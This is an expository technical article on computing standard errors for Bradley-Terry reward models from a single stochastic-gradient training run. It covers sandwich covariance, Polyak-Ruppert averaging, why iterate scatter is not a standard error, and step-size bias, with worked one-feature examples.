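# Standard errors for fitted reward models from a single training run

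## What would a standard error for a reward model measure?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers usually build one from a language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that has a single output, then train the result on comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Comparisons are popular because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank responses to some 33,000 prompts and trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models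 to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Developers mainly use reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher scores. They also use them for best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training of the language model. It generates N responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon that ends with RLHF against an openly available reward model. That stage raised the win rate on a set of creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. Amazon ran it last to give the language model less time to learn to earn high scores without giving better answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, found that accuracy on held-out comparisons is a good guide to best-of-N performance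 and is necessary but insufficient for good RLHF.

A reward model's score is an estimate from a finite and noisy set of judgments. The labelers whom Ouyang and colleagues trained, for example, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A different set of comparisons would have produced somewhat different scores, and a standard error is the usual way to quantify that variation. For a reward model, working out exactly what the standard error measures takes some care.

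### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual statistical model of comparisons goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing the strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), and dividing top and bottom by exp(rᵢ) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In a reward model the score is r_θ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y the response and θ the full list of adjustable parameters. Fitting means choosing the θ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, goes through the algebra from there to the loss that most training code minimises. For one comparison in which y⁺ beat y⁻ it is

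ℓ(θ) = −log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)).

When the two scores are equal, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If the winner's score is 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it is 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset.

If the developer freezes the network and trains only the last layer, the reward is r_θ(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of features the network computes. The loss then depends on the data only through the difference between the two responses' feature lists, and the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on those differences. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 such features for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Classical theory was developed for problems like this one, and a reward model with every layer trainable is a much harder case.

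Adding a constant c to every score leaves every probability and every loss unchanged, because c cancels in the difference (r_θ(x, y⁺) + c) − (r_θ(x, y⁻) + c). The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. Comparisons therefore identify score differences but not the level of the scores. Developers fix the level by convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores before reinforcement learning so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

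Chang and colleagues scored several public datasets with the same reward model. In one, the responses that people had chosen averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In another, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking datasets by these averages because the scores share no zero, so the difference of about 21 points doesn't show that the first dataset has better responses. The comparisons bear on the gaps within each dataset, which are 4.98 and 4.18. Likewise, we can define the uncertainty of the gap between two responses' scores without choosing a zero, but we can't do so for a single response's score.

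### Standard error, coverage and the sandwich covariance

If a laboratory repeated its data collection many times, each time drawing n new comparisons from the same population of prompts, responses and annotators and refitting the model, the estimates would vary. The standard error is the standard deviation of those estimates. When they are roughly normally distributed, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. The interval's coverage is the share of repetitions in which it contains the true value, and this share is near 95% if the interval is valid.

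Statisticians measure coverage by simulation because the true value is unknown in a real dataset. They choose a true value, generate many datasets from it, and count how often the interval contains it. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) reports such a study with 100 and 200 competing subjects. The intervals for the subjects' own merits performed well. For the coefficients on the covariates (measured characteristics that also affect who wins), the normal approximation was off without a bias correction, and bias can shift an interval away from the true value even when its width is reasonable.

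Computing a standard error without the imaginary repetitions takes two definitions. The target parameter θ* is the value of θ that minimises the expected loss over the whole population of comparisons. The full-sample fit θ̂_n is the value that minimises the average loss on the n comparisons actually in hand. At θ̂_n the average gradient (the vector of slopes of the loss, one per parameter) is zero. Let ḡ_n be the average gradient of the same n comparisons at θ*. A first-order expansion around θ* gives

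0 ≈ ḡ_n + H(θ̂_n − θ*), and so θ̂_n − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ḡ_n.

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at θ*. If the comparisons are independent, the average gradient ḡ_n has mean zero and covariance S/n, where S is the covariance of the gradient of a single comparison. Putting the two together,

Cov(θ̂_n) ≈ H⁻¹SH⁻¹ / n.

The matrix H⁻¹SH⁻¹ is called the sandwich covariance. S measures how much the gradient varies from one comparison to the next, and H measures the curvature of the loss around its minimum. The greater the curvature, the less a given variation in the gradient moves the estimate. The standard error of one parameter is the square root of the matching diagonal entry of H⁻¹SH⁻¹/n. For the score gap between two responses in the last-layer model, with feature difference d, the standard error is the square root of dᵀH⁻¹SH⁻¹d/n.

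*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) traces the result to a 1967 paper by Huber. The result requires that the comparisons be independent draws and that H have an inverse. H has no inverse if some change in θ leaves every score difference unchanged. The result is also a large-sample approximation. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) reviews proofs that fitted Bradley-Terry scores approach a normal distribution as data accumulate, and notes that such proofs are considerably harder to obtain when the pattern of which items are compared is irregular.

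If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, S equals H and the sandwich reduces to H⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information. According to Liu and colleagues, a single comparison contributes σ(1 − σ)ΔφΔφᵀ to the Fisher information, where σ is the probability that the first response wins and Δφ is the difference between the two responses' features. A comparison therefore adds little information when its outcome is nearly certain, and none about a feature that has the same value in both responses.

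### What θ* is when the model is wrong

Bradley-Terry makes the strong assumption that a single number can capture everything that matters about a response. This means the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning) must add up, so the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C must equal the log-odds of A beating C. Human choices may not follow this rule, but the software still returns an answer when they don't, because the average loss still has a minimum.

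Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, split the expected loss into a constant and an average, over pairs of responses, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real preference probability and the model's. (The divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.) The average weights each pair by how often the dataset compares it. Minimising the expected loss therefore finds the model family's closest approximation to the real preferences, with priority given to the pairs compared most often. If some member of the family matches the real preferences, the minimum recovers them. Otherwise θ*, the parameter that minimises the expected loss, is only a best fit. Statisticians sometimes call it the pseudo-true parameter, as in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (2012).

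The best-fitting reward model can rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose people prefer response A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 52.5% of the time, and B to C 62.2% of the time, and the dataset contains each pair equally often. A wins more than half its comparisons with each alternative, but with equal numbers of comparisons the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate, which is 52.5% for A and about 55% for B, so it ranks B first. More data of this kind would shrink the standard errors without changing the order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives a similar reversal, in which the fitted scores put B above A although careful deliberation would favour A. The scores the fit converges to in that case depend on which pairs the dataset contains and how often, as well as on what people value.

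*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains that, in regression, the gap between a model and reality does not shrink as the sample grows, but the best approximation is still a definite quantity that can be estimated with the usual accuracy. Buja and colleagues add that a wrong model contributes to the standard error itself. If the target depends on which pairs people compare, chance variation in the sampled pairs moves the estimate by an amount of the same order as noise in the choices. The sandwich includes this contribution, which the shortcut H⁻¹ omits. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) shows for linear regression that the ratio between the two variances can in principle lie anywhere from zero to infinity, so the shortcut can be too small or too large. When the model is right, however, the sandwich can be a less efficient estimator.

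So a valid interval for θ* accounts for the error from having n comparisons rather than infinitely many, but not for the distance between the best-fitting scores and anyone's actual preferences. It also doesn't extend to a different mix of prompts and responses. This is a problem for RLHF, where the language model drifts towards responses that were rare or absent in the annotated data.

### New data or a new run

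Nobody computes θ̂_n exactly for a large reward model. Developers approach it by stochastic gradient descent. At update t the algorithm takes a small random batch of m comparisons, a minibatch, computes the average gradient on it at the current parameter value, and moves a short distance downhill:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − γ_t × (average gradient on the minibatch at θ_{t−1}).

Here γ_t is the step size, or learning rate, and θ_t is an iterate. After T updates, the run has used mT comparisons, counting repeats, and made P = mT/n passes over the data. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train reward models for a single pass, because more passes tend to cause overfitting.

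The starting point and the choice of minibatches are random, so the end of training is random too, even with the data held fixed. Take a laboratory that trains on 10,000 comparisons and finds a score gap of 1.12 between two responses. It trains again on the same file with a new random seed and gets 1.13. Then it pays annotators for 10,000 new comparisons, trains once more, and gets 1.08. The move from 1.12 to 1.13 comes from the algorithm alone. The move to 1.08 mixes a new run with new data. In symbols, if θ_out is what training returns,

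θ_out − θ* = (θ_out − θ̂_n) + (θ̂_n − θ*).

Algorithmic uncertainty is the spread of the first bracket over repeated training runs on the same data. Sampling uncertainty is the spread of the second bracket over repeated data collections, and the sandwich formula describes it. Longer training with suitably shrinking steps can make the first bracket arbitrarily small, but only more comparisons shrink the second. A laboratory that reruns training on the same data with five seeds and gets almost identical scores has found little algorithmic uncertainty, but it can't conclude that the scores are precise, because it hasn't measured sampling uncertainty.

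A standard error can also leave out the randomness of training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry ratings to a stored table of match results and obtains 95% intervals by resampling the rows of the table and refitting 200 times. The paper states that these intervals exclude variation from independent training seeds, freshly generated responses and changes of judge. They measure how much the ratings depend on which matches are in the table. Someone who wants to know whether a retrained model would earn the same rating needs a different interval. *SAUSS* (Lee, Liao and colleagues, 2026), written for econometricians who fit models of consumer choice by stochastic gradient descent, accounts for both sampling and algorithmic randomness. Its intervals are designed to stay valid when the algorithmic part is too large to ignore.

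The resampling method in the ratings example is the bootstrap. It draws n comparisons with replacement from the original n, refits the model, repeats this a few hundred times, and takes the standard deviation of the refitted values as the standard error. It requires no formula for H or S, and Buja and colleagues show that the sandwich estimate is itself a limiting case of a bootstrap. Refitting a table of ratings 200 times is quick, but for a reward model with billions of parameters, each refit is a training run. Ensembles, in which developers train several reward models and compare their scores, also require repeated training, on a smaller scale.

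Plugging estimates into the sandwich formula avoids the refits but requires H, which has one row and one column per parameter. H has a manageable 17 million or so entries for 4,096 last-layer features, but for 6 billion parameters it has 3.6 × 10¹⁹, too many to store.

This is why a method that needs only a single run is appealing. Stochastic gradient descent already visits thousands of parameter values, which people often average to get a steadier estimate (Polyak-Ruppert averaging). Each step reflects both the noise in the gradients and the curvature of the loss, the two quantities in the sandwich formula. If the standard error could be recovered from the path, it would take almost no computation beyond training.

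### A one-feature example

A very small model makes it possible to check such a method against a known answer. Let the reward model have one feature, say whether the response includes a worked example, and score a response θ if it does and 0 if it doesn't. In every comparison exactly one of the two responses has the feature, and that response wins 75% of the time. The score difference is then always θ, and the expected loss is

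L(θ) = −0.75 log σ(θ) − 0.25 log σ(−θ).

Its slope is σ(θ) − 0.75, which is zero when σ(θ) = 0.75, at θ* = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. The curvature there is H = σ(θ*)(1 − σ(θ*)) = 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The gradient of a single comparison at θ* is −0.25 when the response with the feature wins and +0.75 when it loses. These gradients average to zero, and their variance is S = 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875. H and S are equal, as expected when the model is correct.

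The sandwich is 0.1875/0.1875² = 5.33. With n = 10,000 comparisons, the variance of θ̂_n is 0.000533 and the standard error is 0.0231. An estimate of exactly ln 3 would have a 95% interval from 1.053 to 1.144, or 74.1% to 75.8% in win probability. The ordinary formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(0.75 × 0.25/10,000), gives almost the same range.

The 75% is a round number for illustration. Two annotators choosing independently at that rate would agree on 62.5% of pairs, so these judgments are noisier than those of the InstructGPT labelers.

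The example also shows that the standard error depends little on whether the model is true. Suppose that half the prompts are requests for explanations, where a worked example wins 95% of the time, and half are casual questions, where it wins 55%. The overall rate is still 75%, so θ* is still ln 3, H and S are still 0.1875, and the standard error is still 0.0231. But the right score gap is 2.94 for the first kind of prompt and 0.20 for the second. The interval from 1.053 to 1.144 is valid for the score gap implied by the overall rate, but it is far from the right gap for either kind of prompt.

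Now suppose a second model has a single, rare feature. It separates the two responses in only 1% of comparisons, and the response with it again wins 75% of those. In the other 99%, both responses have the feature or neither does, so the score difference and the gradient are zero whatever θ is. The target is still ln 3, but H and S are each a hundred times smaller, at 0.001875. The sandwich rises to 533 and the standard error at n = 10,000 rises to 0.231, ten times the earlier figure, because only about 100 of the comparisons carry information about this feature. The 95% interval around ln 3 now runs from 0.65 to 1.55, which corresponds to win rates from 66% to 83%. A large reward model presumably has many directions like this, in which the loss is nearly flat and even a big dataset contains few relevant comparisons.

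## Why is the scatter of the iterates not itself a standard error?

Each minibatch in stochastic gradient descent pushes the parameters in a slightly wrong direction, so once training is near the minimum, the iterates θ_t keep moving around it. The width of that movement can't be a standard error, because a developer can narrow it by cutting the step size, which adds no information about people's preferences. Under fairly strict conditions, the average of the iterates has the standard error given by the sandwich formula, whatever the step size.

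### The Polyak-Ruppert theorem

Suppose that every minibatch consists of m fresh comparisons, independent draws from the population that training never reuses. Suppose also that the step size shrinks as γ_t = γ₀t^(−a), with a between 1/2 and 1, and let θ̄_T be the average of the iterates over T updates. Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak and Juditsky in 1992 found the limiting distribution of this average. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, restate their result for one draw per update. With m draws, the noise covariance is m times smaller, and the result becomes

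√T(θ̄_T − θ*) → N(0, H⁻¹SH⁻¹/m) as T grows.

The covariance of θ̄_T is therefore about H⁻¹SH⁻¹/(mT). In a single pass mT equals n, so this is also the covariance of the full-sample fit θ̂_n. An algorithm that uses each comparison only once is, in the limit, as precise as exact minimisation over all n comparisons. Neither γ₀ nor a appears in the formula. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) show in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that multiplying the gradients by a fixed positive-definite matrix, a common way to speed up training, doesn't change the covariance either.

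The last iterate is a worse estimate than the average because its typical error shrinks like T^(−a/2), which is slower than 1/√T for any a below 1.

The covariance in the theorem describes how θ̄_T would vary if a laboratory repeated both the data collection and the training. A laboratory with one run has only one θ̄_T, so it can't observe that variation, only the scatter of the iterates within the run.

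### Where the sandwich comes from

The proof begins with the error after update t, e_t = θ_t − θ*. The minibatch gradient is the gradient of the expected loss, ∇L(θ_{t−1}), plus the minibatch's deviation from it, ξ_t. The update is then

e_t = e_{t−1} − γ_t[∇L(θ_{t−1}) + ξ_t].

The gradient of the expected loss is zero at θ* and nearly linear close by, so ∇L(θ_{t−1}) = He_{t−1} + r_{t−1}, where the remainder r_{t−1} is of the order of the squared error. Substituting this and solving for He_{t−1} gives

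He_{t−1} = (e_{t−1} − e_t)/γ_t − ξ_t − r_{t−1}.

Averaging both sides over T updates puts H times the error of the average on the left:

H(θ̄_T − θ*) = (1/T)Σ(e_{t−1} − e_t)/γ_t − (1/T)Σξ_t − (1/T)Σr_{t−1}.

(Strictly, the left side averages θ_0 to θ_{T−1} rather than θ_1 to θ_T, but the difference vanishes as T grows.) The theorem multiplies everything by √T, so any term that shrinks faster than 1/√T still goes to zero after the multiplication.

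With a constant step γ, the sum of differences telescopes: the intermediate errors cancel, leaving only (e_0 − e_T)/(γT). With shrinking steps, the cancellation is incomplete because neighbouring terms have different divisors. This leaves e_0/γ_1, −e_T/γ_T and a sum of terms e_t(1/γ_{t+1} − 1/γ_t). Chen and colleagues show that e_t is typically no larger than a multiple of t^(−a/2). Since 1/γ_t grows like t^a, and the gap between its successive values behaves like t^(a−1), the leftover terms are at most of order T^(a/2). Dividing by T and multiplying by √T gives T^((a−1)/2), which goes to zero because a is below 1.

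The remainders r_{t−1} are of order t^(−a), so their sum is of order T^(1−a). After the same scaling, the sum is of order T^(1/2−a), which goes to zero because a is above 1/2. The exponent a has an upper limit because the effect of the starting point fades too slowly when the steps shrink too fast, and a lower limit because steps that shrink too slowly leave the iterates so far from θ* that the curvature of the gradient matters.

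Only the noise terms ξ_t contribute to the limit. They are not independent, because the noise at update t depends on θ_{t−1}, which depends on all the earlier draws. But each minibatch is fresh, so ξ_t has mean zero given everything that came before, which makes the ξ_t a martingale difference sequence. The martingale central limit theorem applies to such a sequence if the covariances of its terms, given the past, converge to a fixed matrix and no single term dominates. Here the covariance converges to S/m as the iterates approach θ*. So √T times the average of the ξ_t tends to a normal distribution with covariance S/m, and multiplying by H⁻¹ to isolate θ̄_T − θ* gives √T(θ̄_T − θ*) a limiting covariance of H⁻¹SH⁻¹/m.

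The approach to the limit can be slow. In *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Sheshukova, Samsonov and colleagues (2026) bound the largest error that the normal approximation makes in the probability of any convex region, including any interval. Their bound shrinks fastest at a = 3/4, where it falls like T^(−1/4), and they give an example in which the error shrinks no faster at that setting. At this rate, halving the error takes sixteen times as many updates.

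### What the theorem assumes

The proof uses these conditions:

- **Independent draws.** Each minibatch is a new sample from the population. Otherwise ξ_t need not have mean zero given the past.
- **A unique minimiser and an invertible H.** Chen and colleagues assume strong convexity, which means that the expected loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction and at every θ.
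- **Smoothness.** The gradient of the expected loss can't change arbitrarily fast, and the curvature must vary smoothly near θ*. Without this the remainder would not be of squared order.
- **Bounded noise moments.** The covariance of the gradient noise approaches S as θ approaches θ*, and its fourth moment stays finite and grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance from θ*.
- **A suitable schedule and a fixed number of parameters.** The exponent a lies between 1/2 and 1, and the model doesn't grow as data accumulate.

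Even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, θ̄_T centres on the best-fitting θ*, and its limiting covariance is still the sandwich matrix.

Even the one-feature model violates the strong convexity condition if θ can take any value. Its curvature, σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), is 0.1875 at θ = ln 3 but only 0.018 at θ = 4, and it approaches zero as θ grows. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, note that logistic regression satisfies the condition only if θ stays within a bounded region. This restriction is mild for a last-layer model with plenty of data in every direction. The condition is a much more serious problem for a network with every layer trainable, since many different parameter values can fit the data equally well.

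### The spread at a constant step size

Scatter is easiest to study when the step size is constant, because the iterates then settle into a stable pattern of movement. Take a single parameter and ignore the remainder. The update becomes

e_t = ρe_{t−1} − γξ_t, with ρ = 1 − γH.

This is a first-order autoregression: each error is a fraction ρ of the one before, plus new noise. Once the pattern is stable, e_t and e_{t−1} have the same variance v, so v = ρ²v + γ²S/m. Since 1 − ρ² = γH(2 − γH), the solution is

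v = γS/(mH(2 − γH)).

With many parameters, v becomes a covariance matrix Σ that solves HΣ + ΣH − γHΣH = γS/m. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the general equation and shows that a stable pattern exists only if γ is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of H. A simpler theory treats training as continuous in time, which drops the term γHΣH. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) point out in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* that this theory can badly understate the scatter when steps are large. In one dimension, the exact variance is 2/(2 − γH) times the continuous-time value, a factor of 20 at γH = 1.9 but only 1.01 at γH = 0.02.

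For small steps, the spread v is about γS/(2mH), while the squared standard error is S/(nH²). Only the first contains the step size and only the second contains the number of comparisons, and they also contain different powers of H. When the Bradley-Terry model is correct and S equals H, the spread is roughly γ/(2m), almost independent of the curvature, while the squared standard error is 1/(nH). In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, minibatch noise moves the parameter less, but the loss also pulls it back less. These effects cancel in the spread but not in the standard error, so the spread can be the same for a parameter that the data determine well and one that they hardly determine at all.

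In the two one-feature models, H and S are both 0.1875 for the common feature and 0.001875 for the rare one, which separates the responses in only 1% of comparisons. The minibatch size is m = 32, and n = 10,000 as before. The table gives the standard deviation of the iterates over a long run and the coverage of a nominal 95% interval for θ* that uses this standard deviation as the standard error.

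| Feature | Step size γ | Iterate spread | True standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.1 | 0.0397 | 0.0231 | 99.9% |
| Common | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.0231 | 71% |
| Rare | 0.1 | 0.0395 | 0.231 | 26% |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.231 | 8% |

At γ = 0.1 the interval for the common feature is much too wide, and at γ = 0.01 it is much too narrow. The rare feature has nearly the same spread as the common one at both step sizes, although its standard error is ten times larger. This second failure is more damaging, because the developer should be able to use the intervals to identify poorly estimated features like this one.

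Other settings also change the scatter. Doubling the minibatch size halves the variance of the iterates without changing how many comparisons the laboratory has. Momentum, a common variant in which each update carries over part of the previous one, increases the scatter. Mandt and colleagues calculate that carrying over 90% of the previous update multiplies the variance by ten if the learning rate stays the same.

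### From spread to long-run variance

What the spread leaves out is the correlation between iterates. At γ = 0.1 the common feature has ρ = 0.98125, so each error is mostly a copy of the one before. The variance of an average of T such values is not v/T. Two iterates k updates apart have covariance vρ^k, and adding up these covariances for large T gives

Var(θ̄_T) ≈ (v/T)(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = (v/T)(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

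T times this variance is the long-run variance. Since (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = (2 − γH)/(γH), it equals

γS/(mH(2 − γH)) × (2 − γH)/(γH) = S/(mH²).

The step size cancels exactly, and H is now squared. A larger step scatters the iterates more widely, which raises the variance of their average, but it also makes the correlation between them decay faster, which lowers that variance by the same factor. Dividing by T = n/m gives S/(nH²), the squared standard error from the sandwich formula.

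For the common feature at γ = 0.1, the correction factor is 105.7. Multiplying the squared spread, 0.0397² = 0.00158, by this factor gives a long-run variance of 0.167. Dividing by the 312 updates in one pass and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0231. Treating the 312 iterates as independent would instead give 0.0397/√312 = 0.0022, which is about ten times too small. The resulting 95% interval would contain the true value about 15% of the time.

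The same factor implies that a single run gives little information about its own long-run variance. If 105.7 correlated updates are equivalent to one independent draw, a pass of 312 updates contains about three effectively independent draws of the common feature. Three draws are enough to form an average but give a poor estimate of a variance. If they come from a normal distribution, the usual variance estimate has a standard deviation as large as the variance itself.

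The problem is far worse for the rare feature. Its factor at γ = 0.1 is about 10,700, so one pass contains roughly 0.03 of an effective draw, and a single effective draw would take some 340,000 fresh comparisons. About 72% of the minibatches contain no comparison in which the feature separates the responses, and those updates don't change the parameter. If training starts at zero, the parameter reaches only about 0.08 by the end of the pass, against a target of 1.10, and is still thousands of updates away from the stable pattern behind the table's figure of 0.0395. Even if the parameter had started in that pattern, its iterates within one pass would typically scatter by only about 0.005 around their own mean, because they would barely have moved. A developer might well wrongly conclude from this small scatter that the parameter is well determined.

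The starting point also affects the common feature. If θ starts at zero, the average of all 312 iterates is about 0.16 too low, or seven standard errors, because it includes the climb from zero to 1.10. The theorem is silent about this offset because the offset vanishes as T grows. A usual remedy is tail averaging, which discards the early iterates. Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, notes that people often prefer it for large-scale training for this reason. Averaging only the second half of the pass cuts the offset to about 0.015, but it raises the standard deviation of the average from about 0.020 to 0.027. (The first of these is below 0.0231 because a pass this short hasn't reached the limit.)

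Therefore γ cancels only when T is much larger than 1/(γH) for every direction of interest. In practice nobody knows ρ for each direction either, so getting a standard error from a single run requires estimating either the long-run variance from the iterates or H and S separately.

### Iterates as approximate posterior draws

For Bayesian inference, Mandt and colleagues propose choosing the step size so that the spread of the iterates matches that of the posterior, the probability distribution over θ given the data. With enough data, the posterior is roughly normal, centred near the full-sample fit, with covariance H⁻¹/n. Constant-step iterates also have a roughly normal distribution around the minimum. If the two distributions matched, iterates taken far enough apart would be draws from the posterior and would require no extra computation.

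Their derivation draws minibatches at random from a fixed dataset and relies on four approximations: the gradient noise is normal, its covariance is the same throughout the region where the iterates move, the steps are small enough for the continuous-time theory, and the loss is quadratic in that region. They do not expect these to hold early in training, when the parameters are still travelling towards the minimum. The best single step size, the one that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the iterates' distribution to the posterior, is then

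γ = 2mD/(n tr S),

where D is the number of parameters and tr S is the sum of the diagonal entries of S. For the common feature alone this gives γ = 0.034, and the iterate spread at that step size is indeed 0.0231. The rare feature alone would need γ = 3.4.

A model with both parameters has a single step size γ, so it can't use both values. If the parameters don't interact, the formula gives γ = 0.068, and the spread is about 0.033 for each. That is 41% larger than the standard error for the common feature and one seventh of the standard error for the rare one. Changing γ rescales both spreads together, so it can't correct their relative sizes.

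Mandt and colleagues therefore also allow a separate step size for each direction, by replacing γ with the matrix (2m/n)S⁻¹. Under their assumptions, the iterates' distribution then matches the posterior exactly. They tested this on linear regression with wine ratings and protein structures, and on logistic regression with a skin-segmentation dataset. On the protein data, the divergence between the iterates' distribution and the posterior was 1,000.9 with the best single step size and 1.8 with the full matrix. Using a separate step size for each parameter, which ignores correlations in the noise, reduced it only to 678.4, and did worse than a single step size on the skin data. The approach can work, but it requires knowing S, which is one of the two matrices needed for the sandwich formula, and storing and inverting a matrix as large as H. Mandt and colleagues call the full matrix impractical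 for many real problems.

They also consider treating averages over successive one-pass windows as posterior draws. If the model is correct and the step is large enough for the iterates to lose their dependence on earlier values within a window, each average has approximately the posterior covariance, with no need to tune the step size to S. But this gives only one independent draw per pass, and they argue that no method based only on stochastic gradients can do better. A full-rank estimate of the covariance of D parameters needs at least D draws, so the 4,096 last-layer features of the Llama reward model would require at least 4,096 passes. The method also fails in nearly flat directions. For the rare feature at γ = 0.1, the window averages have a standard deviation of 0.039, almost the same as that of the raw iterates, because the parameter hardly moves within a window.

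Even if the tuned iterates matched this posterior exactly, their scatter would not always give a valid standard error, because the posterior's covariance is the shortcut H⁻¹/n rather than the sandwich. When people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, a Bayesian interval from these iterates can have the wrong coverage for θ*.

### The bias of the averaged iterate

The autoregression above assumes a linear gradient, under which the iterates centre on θ*. The logistic loss has a nonlinear gradient, so a constant step size leaves a bias that averaging the iterates can't remove.

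To see why, take the expected value of both sides of the update once the iterates have settled. Because θ_t and θ_{t−1} have the same distribution, the average gradient over that distribution must be zero. For the common feature the gradient is σ(θ) − 0.75, so the average of σ(θ_t) is exactly 0.75. But the logistic function flattens out above ln 3, so an iterate that is too high by some amount changes the probability less than one that is too low by the same amount. For the probabilities to average 0.75, the iterates must lie a little too high on average. Expanding the gradient to second order gives

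bias ≈ −L‴v/(2H),

where L‴ is the third derivative of the expected loss at θ*. Here L‴ = 0.1875 × (1 − 2 × 0.75) = −0.094, so the bias is about v/4. At γ = 0.1 and m = 32 this is 0.0004, less than 2% of the standard error. The average slightly overstates how much people like worked examples.

A bias this small would not harm an interval from 10,000 comparisons. But the bias grows in proportion to the step size and shrinks as the minibatch gets larger, so with one comparison per update and the same γ it would be 0.013, more than half a standard error. It also doesn't shrink as data accumulate. At γ = 0.1 and m = 32, it would equal the standard error at about 34 million comparisons, and beyond that more data would make the interval's coverage worse. Dieuleveut and colleagues prove that, for smooth, strongly convex losses, individual iterates lie at a distance of order √γ from θ* and their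 long-run average at a distance of order γ. The bias disappears if the loss is quadratic, as in linear regression.

The Polyak-Ruppert theorem assumes a step size that shrinks during the run, which avoids the problem. With a constant step size γ, a developer can instead choose a smaller γ for longer runs. As the run length T grows, γ has to shrink faster than 1/√T, so that the bias becomes negligible next to the standard error, but more slowly than 1/T, so that the effect of the starting point still fades.

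Another remedy, Richardson-Romberg extrapolation, requires a second training run. It trains two models side by side with step sizes γ and 2γ and reports twice the first average minus the second. The bias at 2γ is about twice the bias at γ, so the leading terms cancel. In the example the biases are 0.00039 and 0.00080, and the combination leaves an error of roughly 0.00001. *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (2024) shows that if both models see the same minibatches in the same order, the main part of the variance is still the sandwich. Using different minibatches would increase it.

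Babichev and Bach (2018), in *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling*, instead average the predicted probabilities σ(θ_t) along the path rather than the parameters. In the one-feature model this removes the bias completely, because those probabilities average 0.75, which corresponds to log-odds of ln 3. With several features, the method guarantees only that the errors in the averaged probabilities are uncorrelated with every feature. The error for a particular pair of responses can still be nonzero unless the features are rich enough. Each new comparison also requires every iterate, or an approximation based on their mean and spread, whereas an average of the parameters takes no more storage than a single copy of the model.

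## How can one pass over fresh data give a standard error?

When training uses each comparison once, the Polyak-Ruppert average has a covariance of about H⁻¹SH⁻¹/n. To compute a confidence interval, a laboratory must either estimate that matrix during the pass or use a method that doesn't need it. Some methods require only extra calculations during an ordinary run. Others train altered copies of the model on the same data or split the run into several shorter ones.

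Most published descriptions use one comparison per update. With minibatches of m comparisons, each minibatch counts as one draw with gradient covariance S/m, and the number of updates T replaces n.

### Estimating H and S during training

The most direct method is the plug-in estimator, which Chen and colleagues adapt to a single pass. Each update already computes the gradient g_t of the current comparison at θ_{t−1}. The plug-in estimator also computes the matrix of second derivatives at that point, and it keeps two running averages:

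Ĥ = (1/n) Σ ∇²ℓ_t(θ_{t−1}) and Ŝ = (1/n) Σ g_t g_tᵀ.

At the end of the pass, the standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries of Ĥ⁻¹ŜĤ⁻¹/n.

Both averages are easy to compute for a reward model with only its last layer trainable. For comparison t, let Δφ_t be the winner's features minus the loser's, and p_t the model's predicted probability of that outcome. The comparison adds p_t(1 − p_t)Δφ_tΔφ_tᵀ to the sum for H and (1 − p_t)²Δφ_tΔφ_tᵀ to the sum for S.

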